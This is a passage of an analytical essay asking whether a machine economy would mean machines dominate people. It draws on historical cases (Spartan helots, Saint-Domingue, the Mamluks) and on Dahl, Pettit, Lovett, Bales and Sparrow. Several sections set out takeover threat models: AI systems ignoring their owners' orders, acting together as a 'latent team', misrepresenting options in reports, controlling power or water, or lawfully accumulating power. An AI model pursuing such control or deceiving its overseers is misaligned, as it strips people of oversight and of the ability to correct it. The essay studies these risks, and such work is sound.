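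Owners could also do more with their money. According to *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour, so money will matter more. Today, someone who wants to ruin a judge's reputation has to find people willing to help, and one of them may talk to a journalist, but an owner with obedient machines wouldn't need those people.

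Freeman's title is still a little too strong, because a government with a loyal robot army could take the factories from their owners. If the owners and the generals were different people, the generals would probably win, even if they had hardly any income of their own.

### If it came to a fight

All of this assumes that machines do what some human tells them. In the comments on *Four futures for cognitive labor*, Matthew Barnett considered what would happen if they didn't. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that AI systems would have more economic power than people only if they had property rights. Barnett agreed that people who kept their property would probably be economically stronger than AI systems for the foreseeable future. But in a war between people and AI systems, he expected that what each side could produce would matter more than its "legal share of income on paper".

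In the 100-unit economy where people own everything, people receive all the income, but machine work brings in twelve times as much as human work. If the machines stopped cooperating, people would still legally own the factories but would have to run them with their own labour, so the income figures would be almost useless for predicting who would win.

The work figures might not be a much better measure of power. Machines that did 92% of the paid work would lose a fight immediately if people could cut off their electricity and the machines couldn't prevent it. Their ability to produce would help them in a fight only if they could keep producing without human permission, which depends on who controls the power stations, networks and weapons.

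Being able to win a war also doesn't mean that machines would start one. Assadi illustrates his argument about deterrence with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and could easily defeat them in a civil war. They do neither, partly because their own property would then be less safe.

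Alaskans have other protections too, since the voters and soldiers in the other states are their fellow citizens and sometimes their relatives. People facing a hostile machine workforce would have to rely much more on the machines' fear of each other. That fear might keep people safe for a long time, but their safety would no longer depend on their own wages, votes or property.

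## Cases in which those who worked or earned most did not rule

The division of work and income is not a reliable sign of who dominates, because it gives the wrong answer for several societies whose rulers we already know. Korinek's observer from another galaxy would have badly misjudged these societies if it had noted only who did the work, who received the income and what absorbed the output.

### Sparta's helots

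In the early fifth century BC, an unfree population called helots farmed the land of Sparta's citizens. Hodkinson explains in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy* that the citizens lived in the city off what the helots delivered and could spend nearly all their time on politics and war. In *Conquerors and Serfs*, van Wees discusses the poet Tyrtaeus, who wrote that the people of Messenia, a region Sparta had conquered, had to hand over half of every harvest.

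Nobody knows how many helots there were. In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel estimated how many people the land could have fed. He arrived at about 30,000 Spartans, including women and children, and between 69,000 and 219,000 helots, which he regards as probable upper limits. His figures imply that helots ate between 60% and 86% of the available grain, but only because he assumes they ate whatever the Spartans didn't use.

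The helots did almost all the farm work and probably consumed most of the food, and the Spartans couldn't have lived as they did without them. Yet every year Sparta's chief officials formally declared war on the helots, as Cartledge (2024) describes in *Sparta*, so that any Spartan could kill one without religious guilt or legal penalty. The Spartans clearly dominated the people who did the work.

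The helots kept only about half of the harvest, so they weren't far ahead on income. A defender of the argument could point this out, but the argument would then depend on income, and machines receive none in the basic version of the machine economy.

The Spartans worried about how much they relied on the helots. Their treaty of alliance with Athens in 421 BC included a clause on what would happen if the slaves revolted. In about 398 BC a conspirator called Kinadon took a possible recruit to the estates near the city. On each one he pointed out a single enemy, the master, and many potential allies. Kinadon concluded from the numbers, as an observer might have, that the masters could be overthrown, but the authorities caught him before he could act.

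Sparta's dependence on its helots made it vulnerable, but most of them escaped its control only after the Theban army defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC and then invaded. Sparta lost over half of its arable land, according to Kennell in *Agreste genus*, and never recovered its old power. The Messenians founded a free state, but helots nearer to Sparta, who did the same work and also joined the revolt, remained subject for centuries. Kennell thinks these helots lacked the Messenians' collective identity.

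### Saint-Domingue

Just before the French Revolution, the colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, produced about 60% of the world's coffee, according to the US Library of Congress's *Country Studies*. One in eight people in France made a living from trade with the colony, according to Brown University's *Economy*. Enslaved people did the plantation work. They numbered 500,000, compared with 32,000 whites and 28,000 free people of African or mixed descent, according to *Slavery and the Haitian Revolution*, by a history centre at George Mason University.

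Income would have been a much better guide to who ruled than work. In 1780, the richest tenth of the population, which was roughly the free population, received 81% of the colony's income. This is the highest share in Piketty's *歴史的に見た極端な格差*, a Japanese version of a chart that compares extremely unequal societies.

In August 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue rose up, burned plantations and killed many of their masters. Britain and Spain, which both wanted the colony, promised freedom to rebels who joined their armies. French agents there responded by abolishing slavery in the colony in 1793. Napoleon later sent an army to Saint-Domingue, and in 1802 he restored slavery in the colonies France still held. The army lost thousands of men to disease and fighting, and in 1804 Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti.

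The slaves outnumbered everyone else by about eight to one, and the colony was worthless without them, which gave them a great deal of latent power. But they had been doing the work for generations. What was new was that the free population was divided over political rights and foreign governments were willing to arm the rebels. An observer in 1780 who relied on figures about work could have identified who might one day be able to take the colony, but would have been wrong about who ruled it at the time.

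The revolt didn't put field workers in charge either. According to CHNM, army officers and officials ran the plantations in the areas that the rebel general Toussaint L'Ouverture controlled, and the former field hands, though legally free, had to keep working there under army-like rules.

### Migrant workers in Qatar

Foreigners made up 94.3% of Qatar's labour force in 2024 and 99.4% of its private-sector labour force, according to official survey figures in GLMM's *Qatar*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration. All 169,205 people in domestic service were foreign. Qataris were a majority only in government departments, where they held about 53% of the jobs.

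The state owns Qatar's gas, while many of these migrants earn very little. The minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, or about $275, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *قطر*. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed also reported that workers in Qatar sent 43.34 billion riyals abroad in 2025. The country's output was 186.1 billion riyals in the third quarter of that year, according to Arab News' *Non-hydrocarbon sector drives Qatar’s 2.9% growth in Q3* (2025). At that rate, the transfers came to about 6% of a year's output. Migrants' total income is higher, since they also spend part of their wages in Qatar.

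The emir and his government control Qatar, and most citizens have little formal say. Under a law of June 2026, a strike needs the labour ministry's approval and can last at most six working days, according to the National Law Review's *Qatar Introduces Significant Amendments to the Labour Law*. The ministry can also let the employer hire temporary replacements. Qatar couldn't run for long without its migrant workers, but it can easily replace any one of them, because it can send people home and recruit others.

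Migrants in Qatar may soon have more say at work. The government plans to extend committees with elected worker representatives to 895,800 workers, nearly 40% of the workforce, over six years, as Adly (2026) reports in *Qatar charts new course with 6-year labour strategy*. The committees will discuss issues such as safety, training and disputes. If the committees are effective, migrants will gain some influence without doing a larger share of the country's work.

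### Rich minorities without political power

Income is a poor guide to political power when the people who earn it can't protect it. Free people of African or mixed descent were 5% of Saint-Domingue's population but owned a third of the plantation property and a quarter of the slaves. They still couldn't hold public office or practise medicine. The National Assembly in Paris gave political rights to a few hundred of them in May 1791 and took those rights away in September. Its successor restored them the following March. These changes had very little to do with the size of their estates.

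Uganda's Asians were about 1% of the population in the early 1970s and, by a common estimate, received about a fifth of national income, which would make their average income around twenty times the national average. They owned most of the country's larger shops and factories. In August 1972 Idi Amin, an army officer who had seized power the year before, gave them ninety days to leave. His government took over thousands of their businesses and handed many to soldiers and supporters.

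No minority of this kind received most of its country's income, so these cases don't show what would happen if machines kept 60% of it. They do show that money can't always buy safety from a government with an army. This counts equally against the idea that either rich self-owning machines or rich human owners would automatically rule.

One reason income and control so often go together is that control of a government can make people rich. *How rich were the rich* (Milanovic, 2024) compares 53 societies, from Greece in 330 BC to Mexico in 1940, and classifies them partly by what the richest people had, such as land, merchant capital or control of the government. The richest 1% received from around 10% to more than 40% of income. Where control of the government made people rich, an observer could safely infer their power from their income, but a merchant's income is much weaker evidence of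 power.

### Retired people

Most people in a machine economy would live as retired people do now, on income from other people's work or from property. In the United States, people aged 70 and over own about 30% of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve, and few of them have jobs. Younger people grow their food, staff their hospitals and guard their houses, but doing this work has not led the young to rule the old or take their savings.

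Laws and institutions provide part of the protection, and some exist because earlier ones failed. When the carmaker Studebaker closed its Indiana plant in 1963, its pension fund held far less than it owed. People who had already retired got their pensions, but about 4,000 workers in their forties and fifties received only around 15% of the value of theirs. In 1974 Congress passed a law that set funding standards for private pensions, required employers to keep pension money separate from their own, and created a public insurer to cover shortfalls.

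Savers can also lose everything while the law still recognises their property, as people who lived on bonds and deposits did in the German inflation of the early 1920s. When the government introduced a new currency in November 1923, one new mark was worth a trillion old ones. Savers lost their money because inflation had wiped out what the government and other debtors owed in marks, not because workers had taken it.

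Retired people also have protections beyond pension law. They can vote, and workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a worker who supported seizing pensions would be voting against their own future. The comparison with a machine economy is therefore encouraging about whether people can live well without working, but much less encouraging about why the machines doing the work would continue to support them.

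### Horses and wheat

American farms and cities used about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that feeding them took roughly 90 million acres, or about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Consuming so much of the country's crops did not give the animals control over rural America.

Then farmers bought tractors. They mostly stopped breeding replacements for their horses and mules, and sent many of the animals they had to slaughter. By 1960 only about 3 million were left on farms. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. The animals had the use of a quarter of the cropland only as long as people profited from giving it to them.

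Machines in a machine economy would do people's work more cheaply, as tractors did the work of these horses. The big difference is that no horse owned a farm. A horse that owned farmland, and could rely on a court to protect its ownership, might have done very well out of the tractor.

Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* (2014) that wheat domesticated people. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in the Middle East, and it now covers more than two million square kilometres. People cleared stones for it, carried water to it and guarded it, though this often meant harder work and worse diets. Once farming had allowed the population to grow, people couldn't go back to foraging without most of them starving.

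Harari's story describes a trap well, but wheat doesn't control it. Farmers decide which wheat to plant, and in the 1960s many in India and Pakistan switched to new short-stemmed varieties within a few years. The story does raise a possibility that we tend to miss when we look for a ruler. People could become unable to leave a machine economy that served them badly, even if nobody, human or machine, was directing it.

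### The Mamluks

Servants have occasionally taken over. Egypt's sultans bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry and then usually freed them. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for something owned. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who died in 1249, relied heavily on a regiment that the historian David Ayalon put at 800 to 1,000 men. In 1250 its members killed his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

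Egypt's peasants did far more work than a thousand Mamluk horsemen, both before and after the Mamluks took power in 1250, so an observer who judged power by work would have been wrong in both periods. The Mamluks had horses, weapons and the skill to use them. They lived together near the ruler and were intensely loyal to the men they had trained with. They were also the force meant to stop anyone else from seizing power.

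Field slaves had none of this, as events in Iraq four centuries earlier show. In 861 Turkish slave soldiers killed the caliph, and by 870 they had helped to remove three more. In 869 enslaved labourers who cleared salt marshes in the south began a revolt. They sacked Basra and held out for fourteen years before the caliph's army crushed them. Both groups were unfree and fought hard, but the soldiers started out inside the palace with the government's weapons, while the labourers had to build an army from nothing.

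Whether machines would dominate humanity depends more on the kind of work they do than on the amount. Machines that did 99% of the farming and none of the policing would be in much the same position as the marsh labourers. A much smaller number of machines that guarded ministers, ran communications and controlled weapons would be closer to the position of the Mamluks.

### AI laboratories

AI companies are an early case in which the workers are machines. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research.

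Suppose a researcher at one of these companies used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, several times what a typical American software developer earns. The company would presumably spend much less than that to run its own models, and the models would receive none of the money.

People still set the goals. They choose what to train, divide up the computing power and pick the tasks that go to the models, so a model that completed half of those tasks would not be doing half of the research. The models do not run the company, even if they write most of its code. But people at the laboratories could keep formal control while losing effective control, without anyone noticing. A researcher who approves thousands of lines of code a day without being able to check them makes the decision only on paper. We couldn't tell whether this had happened from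 the share of code that AI writes.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who did most of the work | Who received the income | Who held control | What would have misled an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta, about 480 BC | Helots | Split about evenly, with far more per citizen | Spartan citizens | Work and absorption |
| Saint-Domingue, 1780s | Enslaved people | Mostly the free population | White planters and the French state | Work |
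| Qatar, 2024 | Migrants | Largely the state, citizens and firms | The emir and his government | Work |
| Uganda, 1972 | Mostly African farmers | Asians received about a fifth | Amin and the army | Income per person |
| Retired Americans today | Younger people | Both groups | Neither rules the other | Work |
| American farms, about 1915 | Farmers, with horses for heavy pulling | Farmers and landowners | Farmers and landowners | Absorption |
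| Wheat farming | People and their animals | People | People, within limits | Absorption |
| Egypt after 1250 | Peasants | Mamluk officers took much of the land revenue | Mamluks | Work |
| AI laboratories, 2026 | AI systems, for most code | Staff, suppliers and investors | People, as far as anyone can tell | Work |

These cases were chosen as likely failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often each signal fails. But they do refute the claim that whoever does most of the work rules. Income is a noticeably better signal. Measured per person, it would have identified the rulers in Sparta, Saint-Domingue and Mamluk Egypt, mostly because the rulers had used their power to get it. In a machine economy, people might receive all the income merely because nobody had changed the law, which would be much weaker evidence that they were in control.

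### How machines differ from all of them

Machines differ from the human examples in some ways that make them less worrying. Helots and slaves wanted to be free, so their masters had to control them by force. Machines may not want anything, in which case they would have no motive to revolt. Their owners can also test them, retrain them and switch them off, whereas no planter could inspect a slave's intentions or restore him to an earlier state. If these controls worked reliably, Saint-Domingue would be a poor guide to a machine economy.

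The reassuring cases, in which the workers stayed subject, are also weaker because the rulers or people loyal to them kept the work of commanding and fighting. Spartan citizens gave up farming so that they could be soldiers, and Qataris hold a majority of the jobs in government departments. Near-full automation would hand that work to machines too, as if the Spartans had also turned their army over to the helots.

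Machines might also coordinate more easily than people. Kinadon had to approach recruits one at a time, and any of them could betray him. Thousands of copies of one AI system might respond to a situation in the same way without communicating. Systems from rival companies might respond differently, and people could try to preserve those differences by not depending on a single model.

The Messenians and the Haitians both benefited from wars between their masters and other powers. Machines have no foreign army to free them, but rivalry between humans could have the same effect. Britain and Spain offered freedom to France's slaves while keeping their own. A government losing a war might likewise give its AI systems weapons or legal rights that it would never have considered in peacetime.

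The protection that retired people enjoy would be hard to reproduce, because machines don't have elderly parents and won't need pensions. People would have to rely on the law, on how they had built the machines, and perhaps on the machines' interest in secure property.

People would also have more to lose than most of the rulers in these cases. France, for example, remained a great power after losing its richest colony. But if machines stopped working for people in an economy where hardly anyone knew how to do the work, electricity could fail within hours, and food would run out soon afterwards.

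## What domination means and whether this economy meets the definition

Depending on machines isn't the same as being dominated by them, although people who would go hungry if the machines stopped working are in a weak position. A deep-sea diver depends completely on the pump that supplies the air, but the pump doesn't dominate the diver. Someone on the boat who could turn the pump off at will might dominate the diver. Philosophers and political scientists have tried to work out how that person differs from the pump.

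### Getting people to do things

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they do so, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

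Dahl measures the amount of power as

M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A doesn't. He imagines a student with a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher's threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, the teacher's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98.

Dahl's measure doesn't depend on what A intends, so it can also apply to machines, although he considered only relations among people to keep the subject manageable. Suppose the trustees of the robot factory approve 95% of the expansion plans that its AI systems recommend and 15% of the plans that the systems don't recommend. The systems' power over that decision is the difference, 0.80. But a good doctor may have just as much power over a patient's choice of treatment, and few people would say that the doctor rules the patient.

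Dahl also separates power from its base, meaning the resources behind it, such as money, favours and votes. He calls the base inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until its owner uses it, for instance to make a promise or a threat. When machines own themselves in the earlier 100-unit economy, the 60 units they earn are such a base. To measure their power, we would need to know what people do differently because of that income.

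Dahl suggests finding out who runs a company by looking at who proposes things first. In his example, the president announces every new policy and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had suggested each policy beforehand. The records of a machine-run firm could show a similar pattern. That wouldn't settle who runs the firm, though, because a system that had learned its owners' wishes would also propose first and usually win approval.

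### The power to interfere at will

The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to explain when power over others is objectionable. His idea goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference in another's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. One agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does.

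One of Pettit's examples is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking about politics but chooses not to. The employee can speak freely only because the employer allows it. Pettit thinks such power is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

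Preventing domination doesn't always require legal protection. A rich person may leave a poorer neighbour alone for fear of being shunned. Shunning might not bother a machine, so a machine economy would probably have to rely more on laws and technical controls. AI managers would write the reports that owners rely on, so they could also interfere without force by misrepresenting the options.

Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power, since someone who doesn't know they could interfere isn't really able to. An AI system that could black out a city, but had no information about this ability, would endanger the residents as a cracked dam would, but it wouldn't dominate them.

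The philosopher Niko Kolodny's rival account comes closer to the argument from work and income, because it compares how much power people have. As Pettit explains it, one person can be subordinate to another merely by having less power over what third parties do. The people involved must also register the difference, for example when the weaker one gives way. But Kolodny restricts subordination to relations between natural persons, so his account could support a complaint against a billionaire who owned a million machines, but not against the machines themselves.

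### Lovett's three conditions

The political theorist Frank Lovett gives a more precise definition. In Lovett (2010), *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, sets out the conditions for this:

- **Dependence.** Leaving the relationship would cost the weaker party an unreasonable amount.
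- **Unequal power.** The stronger party can interfere in the weaker party's choices.
- **Arbitrary rule.** The weaker party has no check on how the stronger party uses this power.

Income from property can remove dependence. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton gives the example of an independently wealthy employee, whose boss can't dominate them because they could easily do without the job. A newspaper seller at a busy station doesn't dominate buyers either, because they can go to another stand.

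Human owners in a machine economy would be like the wealthy employee in their dealings with any single machine. If hundreds of machines competed to sell bread, a customer could easily leave one for another. But nobody could leave all the machines at once, so whether machines would dominate people depends largely on whether the machines would ever act together.

The meaning of "arbitrary" is also in dispute. Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, distinguish three views, which give different results for software. Suppose an AI system rations a city's water during a drought, using a published formula that the residents can't change:

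- For Lovett, power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it. The formula constrains the system, so its power isn't arbitrary.
- In Pettit's recent work, power is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it. The residents have no control, so the system's power is arbitrary.
- In Pettit's early work, power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. The answer depends on whether anyone would correct the formula if it stopped serving the residents.

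Arnold and Harris prefer Pettit's early view. The choice of definition matters more for machines than for human rulers, because software can follow a rule far more strictly than any official. If machines ran an economy and never broke a published rule, there could be no domination on Lovett's view but a great deal on Pettit's recent one.

### Whether a market or a system can dominate

Pettit and Lovett think that only agents can dominate, either individually or as an organised group. Other philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). In the nineteenth century, some American labour reformers argued that workers without land or tools had to accept some master, even if they could refuse any particular one. The political theorist William Clare Roberts reads Marx as making a broader claim, that market forces themselves dominate people. Producers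 have to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, and they have no one to argue with about it.

Some warehouses already come close to domination by machines. Software assigns the work, and it cuts the hours of workers who fall behind or fires them. The workers usually have no way to contest its decisions. Followers of Pettit would reply that the warehouse's owner dominates the workers through the software. This reply is convincing as long as the owner could change the software, but it wouldn't apply to a system that no owner could change.

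Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no will. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, points out their condition that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions and hold the bank's officials to account. Hamilton worries more about today's advertising and social media algorithms, which give the companies behind them influence that users can't check.

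The claim that software has no will is plausible for a formula that scores loan applications, but less so for a system that makes plans and finds another route when someone blocks the first one. Followers of Pettit count something as an agent if it can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires, and a system that plans this way may at least come close.

If machines are agents, people can also dominate them. In the basic version of the machine economy, the law gives owners roughly the powers of a slaveholder. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke describes an escaped slave who robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber can overpower his victim for a moment, but society still treats him as property, so Gädeke doesn't think he dominates the slaveholder. On her account, a machine that overpowered its owner might not dominate the owner either.

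Blunt gives a reason to doubt that legal status matters so much. People in debt bondage to traffickers live much as slaves do, although no law recognises the arrangement, and it would be strange to deny that the traffickers dominate them. By the same reasoning, denying machines legal personhood wouldn't be enough to prevent them from dominating people.

Two parties can also dominate each other. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law, each of whom could shoot the other at will. People and machines would be in a similar position if people could shut down the data centres and the machines could shut off the water.

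A definition of domination also must not be too broad. The students in a lecture hall could chase out the professor if they all decided to, yet nobody thinks they dominate the professor. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is in a different position, because the diners and staff can count on each other to help throw him out. Lovett calls a group like this a latent team because its members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Machines with different designs and goals might be more like the students, and copies of one model more like the diners and staff.

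### Power to do things and power over people

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, has examined how AI systems that gained power might leave people with less of it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes three forms this could take:

- **Domination**, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation**, in which people lose the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter and friendships.
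- **Disenfranchisement**, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Humanity can lack a say in most of what happens without being poor or under machines' orders. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources, live well and take no orders from machines, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity has no say in most of what happens in the galaxy.

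Bales then looks at a tempting argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So people will lose power.

The argument fails because "power" changes meaning. In the first line it means power-to, the capacity to do many different things. Money and technology give their owners power-to. The second line is true only of domination, a kind of power-over, which always has someone subject to it. A researcher who gets rich by curing a cancer gains a lot of power-to, and so do the patients.

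Concluding that machines dominate people because machines are wealthy is the same mistake. As self-owning machines multiplied in the earlier example, their total pay and people's income both rose. We can't tell from those increases whether either side could give the other orders.

Even power-over isn't always objectionable. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has plenty of power over the team, but the players agree to it and benefit from it.

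### What would restore the inference

Bales shows that extra premises can repair the argument. He assumes that AI systems will seek power, get it, and have no concern for human flourishing. Such systems might seek control over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building rivals.

This requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance is harmless. Near-full automation removes most of the motive to control people for their labour. The motive to prevent resistance would remain for as long as people could cut off the electricity.

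Force would also have to work better than trade. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from people with AI allies of their own, when it could instead offer to pay for what it wanted. Bales notes that trade can also be a way to gain power over others, as critics say of China's lending to poorer countries. But anyone who argues this must still explain how the trading partners lose their freedom, and the amount of trade doesn't explain that.

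Bales thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more likely if some systems have broadly scoped goals, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on when or how. A system with a goal like that always has a use for more resources and a reason to remove even small obstacles. It would need very little if its goal were narrowly scoped, such as advising on one share purchase in the next minute.

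Machines could also incapacitate people without controlling them. If they took over all the farmland for solar panels, people would lose their food without any machine giving them an order. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because machines might take the land whether or not people were useful or threatening to them. It usually does require broad goals, but Bales mentions that a very large number of systems with modest needs could have the same effect, as a swarm of locusts does. A machine economy would have that many systems, so this exception may matter more there than in the cases he concentrates on.

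Wealth could help at several of these steps, since rich machines could buy land or pay for weapons. But to get from wealth to subjection, the argument also needs premises about what machines aim for, whether people can resist, and whether machines would gain by using force. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest premises speculative and is sceptical of a takeover.

### Sparrow's kind master

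The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligent AI and concludes that it would be our master, and we would lose our freedom, even if it always treated us well. He draws on a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. A pet with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

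Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. In Sparrow's view, citizens are free only if they can check their government's power, and ultimately overthrow it, when it fails to convince them. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so they would always have a reason to keep it pleased.

Sparrow thinks freedom would survive only if the AI couldn't act against humanity's interests, and he doubts that anyone could guarantee this. He also wonders whether something with such fixed desires would still be an agent. Pettit's view is slightly less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that an internal constraint on a powerful agent can reduce domination, but only if it disables the agent as a deep neurosis would. Training might qualify if it made a machine unable to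 form a plan against people, but it wouldn't if it only made the machine disinclined to form one. It could be very hard to tell from the machine's behaviour which of these the training had achieved.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. God, if there is one, could also interfere in anyone's life at will, and nobody could overthrow God. Yet many people hope that God exists. To keep that hope, they must reject the view that we should always want to be free of domination.

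Luck also describes two futures in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one, their AI can't act against their interests and they go ahead, while in the other, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons.

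The example does show that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. It is less helpful for deciding whether to build such a machine, because the machine is assumed to interfere only when it should. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have much unchecked power over their children. But children grow up, and courts can step in if parents abuse them. Luck admits that adults are different, and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

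If Sparrow is right, whether machines dominate us depends on what they could do to us, not on how much they earn. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would dominate people even if it owned nothing. A billion simple robots could earn most of a country's income without dominating anyone, as long as people could switch them off.

### Four versions of the economy

The definitions give different answers for different versions of the 100-unit economy. Machines do about 92% of the paid work in all four.

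| Version | Income people receive | Who could interfere at will | Do machines dominate people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own the machines widely and direct them effectively | 100 | Nobody, if courts and elections work | No |
| A few people own the machines and direct them effectively | 100, mostly for the few | The owners | No, but the owners may |
| People own the machines on paper but can't direct them | 100 | The machines | Yes, if they are agents |
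| Machines own themselves | 40 | Depends on law and competition | Possibly |

When ownership of the machines is widespread and people direct them effectively, Lovett's condition of dependence is still met, because nobody could live without the machines. The other two conditions are not met. The machines can affect people's choices only in ways that people have authorised and can stop, so they cannot interfere at will. On Dahl's measure, people have nearly complete power over the machines.

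If a few people own the machines, everyone else may meet all three of Lovett's conditions for being dominated, but by the human owners rather than the machines. Freeman and Davidson fear this outcome, in which the owners rule through machines.

In the third version, suppose the owners order the systems to cut investment. If the chance of a cut is 5% with or without the order, the owners have no power over the decision on Dahl's measure. The owners also depend on the systems and have no check on them. If the systems are pursuing their own goal and know they can ignore the order, both Pettit and Lovett would have to say that the systems dominate their owners.

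But the order might instead get lost among thousands of systems, none of which is trying to defeat it. Pettit and Lovett would then say there is no dominator, though Marx, as Roberts reads him, might still speak of domination. The owners would have lost their influence either way, so Bales's term "disenfranchisement" fits both cases. The two cases would need different remedies, because people might bargain with an agent or set a rival against it, but they would have to redesign a set of interacting systems that nobody controlled.

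Self-owning machines, which several proposals for AI property rights would create, might not dominate anyone. If 466 machines earned only their upkeep and competed for customers, people could always switch suppliers. Human landowners might even dominate the machines, since the landowners could refuse to rent them space for data centres. But if the machines acted as a latent team, or had bought all the power stations and could ignore the courts, people would have no other supplier and no way to check the machines' power.

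People therefore receive all the income in the version where machines most clearly dominate them, but only 40% in a version where machines might not dominate them at all.

### Wealth gained lawfully

Some people would object to the rise of self-owning machines even if it broke no laws. Matthew Barnett has asked why, imagining robots that differ from people only in that they are made of silicon and look like robots. They behave and feel happiness and pain just as people do, and over time they lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth.

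Barnett sees no reason to object to this, because we let humans get rich by lawful means and these robots have the same moral worth. Anyone who worries about a peaceful takeover by other machines should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those machines and these robots.

Barnett rejects two proposed differences between humanlike robots and other machines. The first is that other machines might kill people, while robots so like us never would. But humans have committed genocide against other humans, so being like us would not guarantee that robots wouldn't kill people. The second is that other machines might have different values. Human groups also disagree deeply about values, and Barnett's example is China and the United States.

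One person who replied to Barnett agreed that such robots, and some AI systems that are less like people, should be free to get rich. But they were still alarmed, because lawful means could lead to a terrible result. Machines that held most of the power might decide that people were using too many resources. The machines could then pass laws that reduced people's rights, cull their numbers, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve.

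The reply is strong because an account of domination like Pettit's concerns what the powerful can do, not how they became powerful. Domination can also be legal, as slavery was in many countries. Laws protect people from a powerful group only if that group can't rewrite them alone. If a country had 100 million people and 1 million machines with the vote, and the number of machines doubled every year, there would be 128 million machines after seven years. They could then outvote all the humans without having broken any law.

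This wouldn't necessarily be domination, because minorities often lose elections and a constitution that the machines couldn't change alone might protect people well. It also doesn't completely answer Barnett, since a human majority could do the same to a human minority. His challenge does show that a permanent majority with unchecked power would be objectionable whether it was made up of humans or machines.

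The same person's other reply compares the people who create the machines to people raising a nursery full of babies who, according to an oracle, will one day have enormous influence over the world. It would make sense to raise these babies with more care than usual, even though they would have every right to their influence as adults. Similarly, people could respect the rights of existing machines and still be careful about which new ones to create.

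Bales makes a similar distinction. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that people deciding whether to build them should want this. Barnett's thought experiment begins after the robots exist, so it doesn't settle whether people should build them.

In another exchange, Barnett asked whether it would count as a takeover if AI systems with legal rights and rather alien goals gradually and lawfully gained most of society's wealth and political power. The person who answered said it would, because AI systems that didn't descend from human minds would end up with most of the power. They said the takeover would be bad only if the systems had seriously violated cooperative norms, for example by using violence, or if the future turned out to have very little value.

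### Domination and harm

A definition of domination that makes no moral judgement makes it easiest to separate whether something is domination from whether it is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such definitions from moralised ones, on which power counts as domination only if it involves some moral wrong. With a moralised definition, we would have to decide whether the robots' power was unjust before we could say whether they dominated people. Calling it domination would then give us no new reason to object. If domination is unchecked power to interfere, we can first settle whether it exists and then argue about whether it is bad, as Luck does.

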